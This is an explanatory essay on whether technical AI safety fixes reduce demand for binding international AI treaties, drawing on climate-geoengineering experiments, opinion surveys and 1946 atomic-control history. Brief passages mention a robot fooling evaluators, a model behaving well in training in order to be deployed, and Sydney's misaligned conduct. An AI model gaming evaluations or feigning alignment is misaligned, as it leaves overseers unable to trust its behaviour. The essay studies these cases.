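# Do technical safety solutions for advanced AI reduce demand for binding international governance?

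## What the question asks, and when a fix replaces an agreement

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to keep other people from misusing them. In international AI governance, states try to control the same dangers through common rules and institutions. Many people want both. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes recommendations from a group of leading scientists from East and West, who asked states to agree on technical and institutional preparations for advanced AI and to create an international body to bring together their AI safety authorities.

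Some people who favour binding rules worry that if researchers announce that they know how to make advanced AI safe, voters and ministers may decide that a treaty is not worth the trouble. Others reply that a treaty needs the research, because somebody has to work out what a safe system is and how an inspector could recognise one. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because participants use the same words for different things.

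### The terms

A technical fix is a method or device that its supporters say will reduce a danger without changing what anyone is allowed to do. Airbags, unlike driving bans, are a technical fix for road deaths. For AI, the main candidates are alignment methods and safeguards, such as filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. A fix counts even if it doesn't work, because people can still believe in it.

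*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment narrowly as the extent to which an AI system acts in a way that its developer intended, and that definition suffices here. It does not require the developer to have good intentions. An aligned system is a better tool for someone who wants to do harm, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is the raw power it would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. On his view, even complete success at alignment would leave a great deal of residual risk, the danger that remains once a fix is in use.

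Binding international governance means legal obligations that states accept, with some means of checking and enforcing them. It excludes summit declarations and companies' own safety policies. As of October 2026, there is no binding international treaty on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day).

The absence of a treaty does not prove that nobody wants one. Demand for governance is how much publics, officials and firms want binding rules, and supply is whether states can negotiate and enforce them. Demand can be high even when supply is low. Barrett (1999), writing about international cooperation in general, used the prisoner's dilemma to show how. In that game each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. States may therefore fail to sustain an outcome they would all prefer when there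 is no authority above them. A technical fix could weaken demand without affecting supply. It could also improve supply without affecting demand, for instance by giving inspectors a better instrument.

### Weinberg's bargain

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who long directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. In his best-known defence of the idea, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a harmful way, and that solving it means persuading all of them to stop. He thought a technical problem needs far fewer decisions. Once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, in Weinberg's view, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

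One of his examples was the intrauterine device, which requires a single decision where the contraceptive pill requires one every day. Another was using cheap nuclear power to desalinate seawater, because asking Californians to use less water is slow and uncertain. He credited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader with the observation that building safer cars reduces road deaths faster, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. He also proposed, while calling the claim presumptuous, that the hydrogen bomb was the closest thing anyone had found to a technological fix for war, because it frightened leaders and didn't require them to become better people.

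Weinberg's definition of a "technological fix" covered two kinds of fix, but later users of the phrase tend to keep only one. A fix might eliminate a social problem without changing people's attitudes, or it might alter the problem so that people could resolve it more easily. His definition allows for both what economists call substitutes, which would lower the added value of an agreement, and complements, which would raise it.

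He was also more open about the limits of technological fixes than his reputation suggests. Fixes, he wrote, tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. Technology could widen the options and gain time, but it would never replace social engineering, his term for changing behaviour through law, education and organisation. He doubted that Americans would have worried nearly so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been at hand as a neat solution. On that account, an available remedy draws attention to the problem, contrary to the fear that it makes people complacent. The essay is advocacy rather than evidence in the modern sense. It takes its examples from contraception, water and war, and ends by urging the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems.

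### Four claims that people run together

The claim that technical fixes reduce demand for rules can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The question can mean whether people who believe in a fix support rules less. That could be true whether or not the fix works. Guest and colleagues describe a "false sense of security" that could arise when a system merely looks aligned, or when a technique works on current systems but fails on more capable ones. Their example is Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved in blatantly misaligned ways in early 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to improve it. They suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not, since the episode made more people aware of the problem and caused little harm. This is a judgement about one incident, and no measurement of opinion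 supports it.

A different claim is that a fix makes developers or states take more risk. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because they are, or think they are, protected from the consequences. A related effect, risk compensation, is when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more riskily, which cancels some or all of the gain. Two works make versions of this argument about AI, though neither reports an experiment. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley". A developer will keep a wildly unreliable system off the market out of self-interest. If alignment work makes the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become profitable for the developer, who bears only part of the harm, while the danger to everyone else is still too high. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, has a starker version, in which a climber who is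 bound to fall gets chalk for her hands and so falls from higher up. The conclusion follows only if the fall is certain, and people dispute whether failure is certain for AI.

Another claim is that a fix gives opponents of a treaty an argument. This doesn't require complacency, because a company that understands the dangers can still point to its safety research when a legislator proposes a law. Guest and colleagues mention avoiding regulation as one possible motive for "safety-washing", meaning work that a developer does more to appear safe than to reduce risk.

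Finally, a fix that works may make a treaty less necessary, in which case lower demand for one is justified. Advocates of treaties tend not to discuss this possibility. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge it in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, writing that negotiating an international agreement on a safety measure could waste time and resources where individual organisations can implement the measure alone. They add that the opposite error is just as possible, and that focusing on single firms is a waste where the measure cannot work without international coordination.

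If a survey finds that support for a treaty drops after people read good news about alignment, the drop could reflect complacency or good sense. Nobody can tell which from the survey without also knowing how good the news really was. A lobbyist's argument may be widespread and still persuade no one. And if developers respond to better safeguards by releasing more dangerous systems, the public may want stricter rules than before.

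### A test, with numbers

To tell a warranted fall in demand from a mistaken one takes some way of saying what an agreement is worth. The test used from here on is home-made. No work cited here proposes it, and the figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A state gains from an agreement when

(risk without it − risk with it) × loss > cost of joining.

Let the loss from a catastrophe be 100 points, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth one point. The loss from joining includes every disadvantage to the state, such as slower growth, foreign inspections and giving up a possible military advantage.

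In an example with no technical fix, risk is 10% without an agreement and 4% with one, and joining has drawbacks equivalent to 5 percentage points of risk. The agreement is worth having because it reduces risk by 6 points.

Suppose researchers now find Fix A, which every developer adopts voluntarily. Risk falls to 5% without an agreement and 2% with one. The agreement now cuts risk by only 3 points, and the state still needs a cut of 5 to justify it, so the state drops it. Risk ends at 5%, which is higher than the 4% it would have been with an agreement and no fix.

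Fix B is a method that developers adopt only where someone requires it. Without an agreement, few developers use it, and risk falls only to 9%. With an agreement, they all have to use it, and risk falls to 1%. The agreement now lowers risk by 8 percentage points, more than it did before the invention.

In the last case, the state believes Fix A works, but the fix does nothing. The state bases its decision on the 5% and 2% figures, drops the agreement, and still faces a risk of 10%.

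| Case | Risk without agreement | Risk with agreement | Gain, against a cost of 5 | Choice | Risk that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 10% | 4% | 6 points | Join | 4% |
| Fix A works | 5% | 2% | 3 points | Stay out | 5% |
| Fix B works | 9% | 1% | 8 points | Join | 1% |
| Fix A believed in, but useless | 10% (state expects 5%) | 4% (state expects 2%) | 6 points (state expects 3) | Stay out | 10% |

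Fix A is a substitute for the agreement, and Fix B is a complement. The difference is whether developers would use the fix without being told to, and it has little to do with how clever the methods are.

With Fix A, risk is higher than it was under the agreement, but the state is better off by its own count. Under the agreement it bore 4 points of expected loss and 5 points of cost, 9 in all, and now it bears 5. A fix that works can raise risk in this way, but it cannot leave a state that judges correctly worse off on its own terms. The useless fix does leave the state worse off, since it bears 10 points when it could have borne 9.

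So much depends on what the loss includes. A government that considers only its present citizens may put it at 100. If future generations count too and the figure is 200, the agreement is worth 6 points even after Fix A, and the state should keep it. Someone who regards the loss as close to infinite will want the agreement under any fix that leaves a gap between the two risk figures. Much of the dispute over whether technical progress makes treaties unnecessary is probably about the size of this loss.

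A modest fix can leave a state at greater risk by replacing an agreement. Suppose a method that everyone adopts removes a fifth of the danger, leaving a risk of 8% without the agreement and 3.2% with it. The agreement then reduces risk by 4.8 points, just less than the state requires to keep it. The state drops it and faces a risk of 8%, double what it would have faced with the agreement alone. In this example, any universally adopted fix that removes more than a sixth of the risk leads the state to drop the agreement, but the outcome is safer than the agreement alone only if the fix removes more than 60%.

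The test leaves out a lot. It considers one state in isolation and assumes that the others would keep their word. It also holds behaviour fixed, so the figures would be wrong if developers responded to Fix A by racing harder. Finally, it keeps the cost of joining at 5, although a fix may change that cost, for instance by letting inspectors check compliance without seeing trade secrets.

Both types of fix have real-world counterparts. The hope behind Fix A is stated most clearly in climate policy. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the argument that if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it, and diplomats will have no burden left to divide among countries. Some AI alignment research fits that description. Guest and colleagues observe that a system that does what its developer intends is also a more useful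 product, so companies already have strong reasons to pay for the work.

Other safety measures cost money and bring in no customers, and their record looks more like Fix B. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Its signatories conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. This evidence does concern AI, but it is an expert judgement with no count of incidents.

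### Who has to act

Whether a fix spreads unprompted depends partly on how many people have to do something before anyone is safe. Economists have a theory for this. A public good is one that everybody can enjoy, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's use does not diminish. The usual assumption was that the amount available equals the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the minimum or the maximum:

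- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Each x is what one member of the community provides, and X is what all of them get. A chain is as strong as its weakest link. A cure for a disease is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory has to find it.

People provide too little of most public goods, but Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. A member who skimps on one link weakens the chain for himself too, so he gains little by shirking, whereas a laboratory that wants a cure can hope that another will pay for it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn under each of the three rules, and the results matched the theory. These were laboratory games unrelated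 to AI.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) carried the idea into international relations and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that best-shot goods are the easy case. According to Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009), Barrett classified global public goods by how many countries must cooperate. A missile system that deflects an asteroid needs only one capable country, whose own benefit may exceed the whole cost, while eradicating polio needs every country. The two accounts are compatible because the difficulty of each case depends on the members. Hirshleifer's weakest-link goods are supplied well when every member wants them. If one member does not care, or is too poor or disorganised to do its part, the minimum drops to that member's level and the others' efforts are wasted. Best-shot goods are easy when one member is rich and worried enough to pay alone, though Anomaly notes that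 leaders would still rather have another country pay.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments build superintelligence. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a "single best effort" good, like asteroid defence. It classed refraining from a race, and from seizing the benefits for one country, as "mutual restraint", like the non-use of nuclear weapons. The distinction matters for treaties because, in Barrett's table, enforcement is not normally a difficulty for single-best-effort goods but is one for mutual restraint.

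Blomquist and colleagues find more than one kind of problem within AI safety. One team's breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, could serve every developer. But unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, much as an outbreak in one country can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly observes that strong security at one firm protects people little if its competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, also points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones. These arguments rest on the structure of the problem and do not estimate how much danger the least careful developer adds.

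The discovery of a safety method is a best-shot good, because one published technique may serve every developer. Its use is closer to a weakest-link good, because one careless developer may endanger everyone. If the technique benefits the developers who use it, as alignment does when it improves the product, even careless developers have a reason to adopt it, and the method behaves like Fix A. If it slows them down or reduces their sales, they have a reason to skip it, and the same method becomes Fix B.

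Even discovering a technical fix may depend on restraint elsewhere. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a joint international project to build safe AI would still need a ban everywhere else to give the collaborators enough time. (The page opposes such a project anyway, arguing that nobody has the technical ability to succeed.) If the page is right about time, even the best attempt to find a fix would need an international agreement.

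### When fixes succeed

All of this assumes that a fix exists. In December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published "Three rules for technological fixes" in *Nature*, an opinion piece that tried to predict which social problems technology can solve. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they wanted to help policymakers decide where to apply such fixes and what to expect of them. In Hill's account, *Three rules for technological fixes*, their main contrast was between childhood vaccination and teaching children to read. Both have been studied extensively, but research has done far more for vaccination.

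The rules explain the difference. The first is that the technology should embody most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. A vaccine works inside the body even if the clinic is badly run, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the home. The second is that people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, who later formalised the rules, treat them as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choice. The rules are rules of thumb, and Sarewitz and Nelson did not have AI in mind.

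Alignment only partly satisfies them. Safety training reaches users inside the model, somewhat as a vaccine reaches patients in a vial, but only if the developer applies it and nobody removes it afterwards. Guest and colleagues recommend limits on openly releasing the most powerful models because malicious users can remove the safeguards.

The requirement of clear criteria is harder to meet. A doctor can tell whether a vaccine works by counting sick children, but an AI system's behavior can mislead the people evaluating it. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was trained to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. They also discuss the possibility that a more capable system would behave well in training so that its developer would deploy it.

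People also disagree about what safety is. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh ask which technical experts are trained to decide whose values an AI system should follow, or which harms are significant. Like Weinberg, they use the example of a safer car. They write that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died at much higher rates.

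In 2023, the field had a standardised core in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues doubted that it would keep working on more capable systems. Unlike vaccine manufacturers, who do not make the disease stronger, AI developers make the systems their safety methods must control more capable every year.

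## Does hearing about a technical fix lower public support for rules?

Most of the experiments on this question come from climate policy, where the costly rules are carbon taxes and emission cuts. Researchers have tested public reactions to carbon removal, which uses forests or machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air, and to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The best-known form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, or spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere. These studies don't concern AI, but they are the nearest experimental evidence because participants learn of a technical fix and then decide how much they want a costly rule, or how much of their own money to give up.

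### Reassurance and alarm

The worry is that people who hear of a remedy will feel less threatened by the problem and become less willing to accept the burden of rules against it. But they may doubt that the remedy works, or believe in it and stay just as worried. They may also want the rules for reasons that have little to do with danger. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, mention an earlier suggestion that people may prefer polluters to make a sacrifice and dislike relying on technology instead.

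News of a technical fix can also alarm people. Those who learn that scientists are seriously discussing putting sulphur in the stratosphere to cool the planet may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, a reaction climate researchers call a clarion call. Or they may fear the fix itself and support emission cuts so that nobody ever has to use it. Governments could react similarly. Cherry and colleagues cite game-theoretic models from 2012 in which a credible threat of future geoengineering gives self-interested countries enough reason to cut emissions more now and to form meaningful climate agreements.

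Reassurance and alarm can work on the same person at once, so it helps to write the effect as a sum:

total effect on support = a × b + c

Here a is the change in perceived threat that the news causes, b is the change in support that goes with each unit of perceived threat, and c is the news's effect on support through any other route, such as dislike of the technical fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the news lowers perceived threat by half a point on a seven-point scale, and that each point is worth 6 percentage points of support. Reassurance then lowers support for the rule by 3 percentage points. If dislike of the fix adds 4, support rises by 1 overall. From the same data, a researcher would report a loss of support by looking only at a × b, or a small gain by looking only at the total.

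### The climate experiments

The best-known evidence that technical fixes reassure people comes from research on carbon removal. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kim Wolske and colleagues published a survey of nearly 1,000 American adults, described by EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. Some participants read about direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide from the air, or about power plants that burn crops and bury the carbon. Reading about these technologies reduced the perceived threat of climate change, and lower perceived threat was associated with weaker support for climate policies. The pattern appeared across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect, and it raised support among conservatives. EPIC suggests that readers may have expected forests to remove too little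 carbon to change the threat, or may have found them more natural.

That result concerns a × b, the path from reading about carbon removal, through fear, to policy support. The experimenters randomly assigned who read about carbon removal but could not randomly assign who felt afraid, so the link between fear and policy support is still a correlation. The same researchers later ran two more experiments, one of which varied information about climate damage and carbon removal separately. *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, published by CLOSUP, a policy research centre at the University of Michigan, describes the results as mixed, and its headline goes against the 2017 finding. Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) still describe the results of carbon removal studies as conflicting.

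The evidence that hearing about a technical fix reassures people is weaker for solar geoengineering. In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, Fairbrother (2016) gave some members of a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to the technology. The introduction had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or on their trust in climate science.

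Cherry and colleagues found slightly higher support for a carbon tax among people who had read about solar geoengineering. In June 2020 they asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax that would start at $15 a ton and cost the average person about $10 a month. Half the participants first read a summary of solar geoengineering. Support was 68.7% among those who had read it and 65.5% among those who hadn't, a gap that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.172). After adjusting for participants' characteristics and opinions, the researchers found a statistically significant gap of 3.5 points (p = 0.040).

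All of the gain came from people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who already liked the tax. Support rose from 79.8% to 86.1% among egalitarians but barely moved among people with hierarchical values, from 45.6% to 45.7%, so the news widened an existing divide. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape views of risk, found nearly the opposite in an experiment with American and British participants. It also found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis, but its results suggested that geoengineering might reduce polarisation over climate science. The results may differ only because one study measured votes on a tax and the other measured judgements about science.

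*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) reports a German experiment from spring 2015 that used real money. Participants received €10 each and could spend any of it on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone read basic facts about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of aerosol injection, and another read extra material on future climate change, to check whether a longer text was enough to change behaviour. The longer text alone did not change it. People who read only the basic facts bought 4.0 offsets on average, those who read the longer climate text bought 4.2, and those who learned about aerosol injection bought 4.6. As in the American study, the raw differences were not significant. After adjustment, learning about aerosol injection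 raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets (p = 0.011).

Both adjustments are questionable because they rely on answers participants gave after reading about the technology. Merk and colleagues adjusted for how effective people thought offsets were and how strongly they felt obliged to act, while Cherry and colleagues adjusted for how well people thought the tax would work. If the reading changed those answers, adjusting for them can hide part of a real effect or create a false one. The German analysis also left out 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, most of them because they finished in under twelve minutes.

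By a rough calculation, the unadjusted American figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points in support for the tax to a rise of about 8. They rule out a collapse in support, but they don't show that it rose. A small fall is still possible and could matter in a close vote.

Merk and colleagues also tried to find out why reading about aerosol injection did not seem to weaken people's efforts to cut emissions. The technology could reassure only people who thought it would work, so the researchers looked at those participants separately. They bought no fewer offsets than people who had not read about it. But the group was small, since only 211 people in the final sample had read about the technology, and a modest drop could have gone undetected. Of those who read the text, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about the climate and only 3% said less. People whose alarm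 had not changed also bought more offsets, however, so greater alarm cannot fully explain the result. The researchers conclude that people cut emissions to keep aerosol injection from ever being needed. The evidence is suggestive at best, because participants who had no objection to laboratory research on the technology also bought more offsets.

All these participants acted alone, but a treaty depends on how people respond to one another. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, in which 120 students played a game for money in groups of three. In each of fifteen rounds, every player received 100 units and could pay some of them into a fund that protected the whole group from losses. From the sixth round, some groups could also use geoengineering if they had contributed too little. Geoengineering was free but imperfect,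 and too much of it was as harmful as too little. The highest level that any player chose applied to all three, which made it a best-shot good in Hirshleifer's sense.

In the first five rounds, players with and without geoengineering both contributed about 48 units. Later, average contributions fell to 32.6 without geoengineering but only to 41.0 with it (p = 0.029), so the option slowed the decline in cooperation. Cherry and colleagues think players kept contributions higher to protect themselves from each other, because whoever liked geoengineering most tended to use too much of it, and larger contributions reduced the need for it. However, the players could not talk or make binding promises, so the game measured how much people give voluntarily, not whether they would vote for an agreement.

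### Why the results differ

Whether participants had real money at stake does not explain why the results differ, because the surveys that asked only for opinions found a fall, no change and a small rise in support. The two experiments with real money both found more effort, but they measured private contributions, and someone can buy offsets while opposing a carbon tax. The surveys on taxes and policies are more relevant to whether a fix reduces demand for rules, even though their respondents had no money at stake.

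How complete the remedy sounds probably matters more. Cherry and colleagues cite 2019 work by Raimi and others in which solar geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts when the text presented it as a major solution. The text Cherry and colleagues used was moderate, and the German one gave both the risks and the benefits of aerosol injection. Neither presented the problem as nearly solved.

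The public's response in this finding is more reasonable than it looks. If a trusted source says a remedy will solve most of a problem, readers who believe it have good reason to want less of an expensive rule. The harm comes when the remedy doesn't work as promised, as with the useless fix in the earlier example. Whoever overstated the remedy is then at fault, and accurate information should do much less harm. The results for the moderate texts in the solar geoengineering experiments are consistent with that.

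Remedies also differ in how frightening they are. Many people recoil from the idea of spraying sulphur into the sky, which could offset any reassurance it provides. Filtering carbon dioxide out of the air provokes less dread, and the clearest sign of reassurance appeared for carbon removal. Most AI alignment work is more like carbon removal in this respect, since few people will be frightened to learn that a chatbot follows instructions more reliably. A plan to have powerful AI systems supervise other powerful AI systems could be an exception, because it might sound to the public like a reason for more rules. Climate experiments can't settle how people would react to either kind of AI remedy, but the results for solar geoengineering are a poor basis for assuming that good news about alignment would not lower support for rules.

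### Expecting complacency in other people

People readily believe that a technical fix will make others complacent. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, had a representative British sample read an argument that geoengineering poses a moral hazard or an argument that it does not. Participants found the moral hazard argument more convincing. But Fairbrother found that hearing about geoengineering did not change most British people's support for energy taxes.

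This gap between what people expect of others and what others do can itself cause harm. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes an experiment in which groups tried to avert a simulated climate disaster. One member of each group was the policymaker, who could use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute towards averting the disaster. *Climate Games* (2024), by the same researchers, explains the basic game. Players receive real money and have a good chance of losing it in the disaster, but they keep what they have left if the group contributes enough.

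The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. The policymakers had expected them to stop, so they held the technology back, although everyone would have been better off with it. The Cultural Cognition Project describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which opposition based on the moral hazard argument delayed a very basic experiment by Cambridge scientists. The experiment involved a high-pressure hose attached to a helium balloon.

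In AI, the same expectation could lead people to withhold good safety work, or good news about it, for fear of what the public would do. Guest and colleagues came close to this position in their remarks on Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. The game is a reason to check how the public actually responds before acting on that expectation. But the citizens in the game could see the disaster they faced and understood the rules, which is hardly true of the public and advanced AI.

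### Opinion on AI rules

Two large surveys found that people who think AI is dangerous want more regulation of it, but neither included an attempt to change how dangerous respondents thought AI was.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and said how strongly they agreed that it requires regulation. Average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country, and was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it.

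Each respondent then chose one proposal from each of nine invented pairs for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only roughly 3 points more likely to choose one if it applied internationally rather than nationally, and this difference was largest for military AI.

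Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, though a treaty would most need support in those two countries. The international proposals also did not amount to a binding treaty, since they didn't mention inspections, penalties or costs. The survey shows broad demand for AI regulation and a mild, uneven preference for international rules.

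The random variation shows which features made a proposal more attractive, but not what would happen if people came to see AI as less risky, because the researchers measured perceived risk and did not alter it. A general distrust of new technology may lead people both to see more danger in AI and to want more rules for it, in which case a reassuring announcement might change neither. Some people may have favoured regulation first and noticed the dangers later. Even if fear does drive support, an announcement about alignment might not reduce fear. It could alert people to a problem they had never considered, as the text on aerosol injection did for many of the Germans.

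Perceived risk may also affect how strict people want rules to be, but not who they want to make them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's comparisons, perceived risk was associated with a stronger preference for safety over innovation. The stronger preference for international rules was among people who favour cooperation between countries even if it means giving up some sovereignty. If these associations are causal, reassurance would weaken public support for strict rules without much changing views on who should make them. Support for a treaty would still fall, because people who want fewer rules would also want fewer international ones.

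An older American survey comes closer to measuring the belief that alignment is solved. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used answers from 1,099 adults in mid-2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for several bans, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. They also measured trust in AI companies in three parts, one of which was whether respondents thought an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.

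People who trusted the companies more supported both policies less. A rise of one standard deviation in that trust went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for slowing development and 0.11 in support for bans. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) When Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, the figure for slowing development shrank to 0.14 and the one for bans was no longer statistically significant. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in it went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing development and 0.59 in support for bans.

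We would see this pattern if confidence in developers made people feel safer and therefore less keen on restrictions. But a general unease about AI could produce much the same pattern by lowering trust and raising support for restrictions. The seven-country survey, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Perhaps people who trust companies accept regulation in principle and object only to slowdowns and bans, or perhaps the belief that developers can control their systems matters more than trust in general. The surveys differ in year, country and wording, so we can't tell from comparing them which explanation is right.

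### A direct test for AI

To test whether good news about alignment lowers support for a treaty, researchers would have to decide at random who hears the news. They could first ask participants how worried they are about AI, so that any later adjustment for worry uses answers the news couldn't have changed. One group would then read an account of the dangers. A second group would read the same account, followed by a report of an alignment method that works on current systems but may fail on more capable ones. A third would read the account and a report that the method has solved the problem. The first group's text would need extra material to match the length of the others, as in the German experiment.

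The experiment should measure support for a specific treaty with stated drawbacks, much as the American study asked about a specific tax. Participants might vote on an agreement that opens large data centres to foreign inspectors and delays new AI products by a year. They would also rate a national law and a voluntary pledge by companies, because support could shift from one option to another without falling overall. They could also donate part of their payment to a campaign for or against the treaty, which would show whether they would give up money to back their view.

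Such an experiment would not show whether a fall in support was complacency or good sense, but adding two more groups could. Both would read that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 5% without the treaty and 2% with it. Only one group would also read that the figures were 10% and 4% before researchers found a better alignment method. The treaty removes 3 percentage points of risk in either case, so by the earlier test both groups have the same reason to support it. If the group that hears about the breakthrough is less supportive, the difference comes from hearing about it, not from the remaining danger. The lower support could still be rational if those readers expect more breakthroughs, so the researchers should ask them what they expect.

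The study would need roughly 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.5 points, the size Cherry and colleagues reported. That is over three times as many as they had. It should also include officials and legislative staff, even if there are far fewer of them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and people who draft treaties come mostly from that group.

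## How a promised fix becomes an argument against a treaty

Officials usually learn of a technical fix long before it works, when it is still a research programme with a budget or an assumption in a forecast. They have to decide at that stage whether to accept limits. The evidence on how they decide is historical, and none of it concerns AI. The cases here are the American plan of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, the Soviet-American summit at Reykjavik in 1986, and the climate targets that governments have set since 1992.

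### Counting a benefit before it arrives

In the earlier example, an agreement cut the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and cost the equivalent of 5. If Fix A worked, the agreement was worth only 3 points and the state stayed out. Now let Fix A be a research project that succeeds with probability q, and suppose the state has to decide once and for all before anyone knows the result. The agreement's expected value is

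6(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 3q

This falls below 5 when q is more than one third. A fix that will probably fail can therefore prevent an agreement, even when the state judges the odds correctly.

If the fix has a 20% chance of success, the agreement is worth 5.4 points and the state should join. Planners who mistakenly assume the fix will work will value the agreement at 3 points and advise against it. There is then an 80% chance that the fix fails, leaving the state as badly off as it was with the useless fix.

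A promised fix can also give a state more to lose by joining an agreement. If the agreement restricts the tests that the fix needs, signing may mean giving up the fix, which people who have staked money or reputation on it will count as a loss. A state that values the agreement at 6 would join if it expected to lose 5 by doing so, but would refuse if the promise raised that loss to 7, even though the danger is the same.

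### Denaturing, 1946

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A reactor can produce both power and plutonium, and the report concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against a government that diverted the plutonium to weapons. It proposed instead that an international authority own and run the dangerous activities, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production.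 Inspectors would not have to work out what a uranium mine was for, because any mine the authority did not own would be a violation.

Nations and companies could keep the safe activities, and denaturing made that category much larger. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, a producer mixes in another isotope of the same element. The isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The mixture can still fuel a reactor but can't readily be used in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues thought that power stations using denatured fuel would be safe in national hands with minimal supervision, and that this could open about half of all atomic power to competition.

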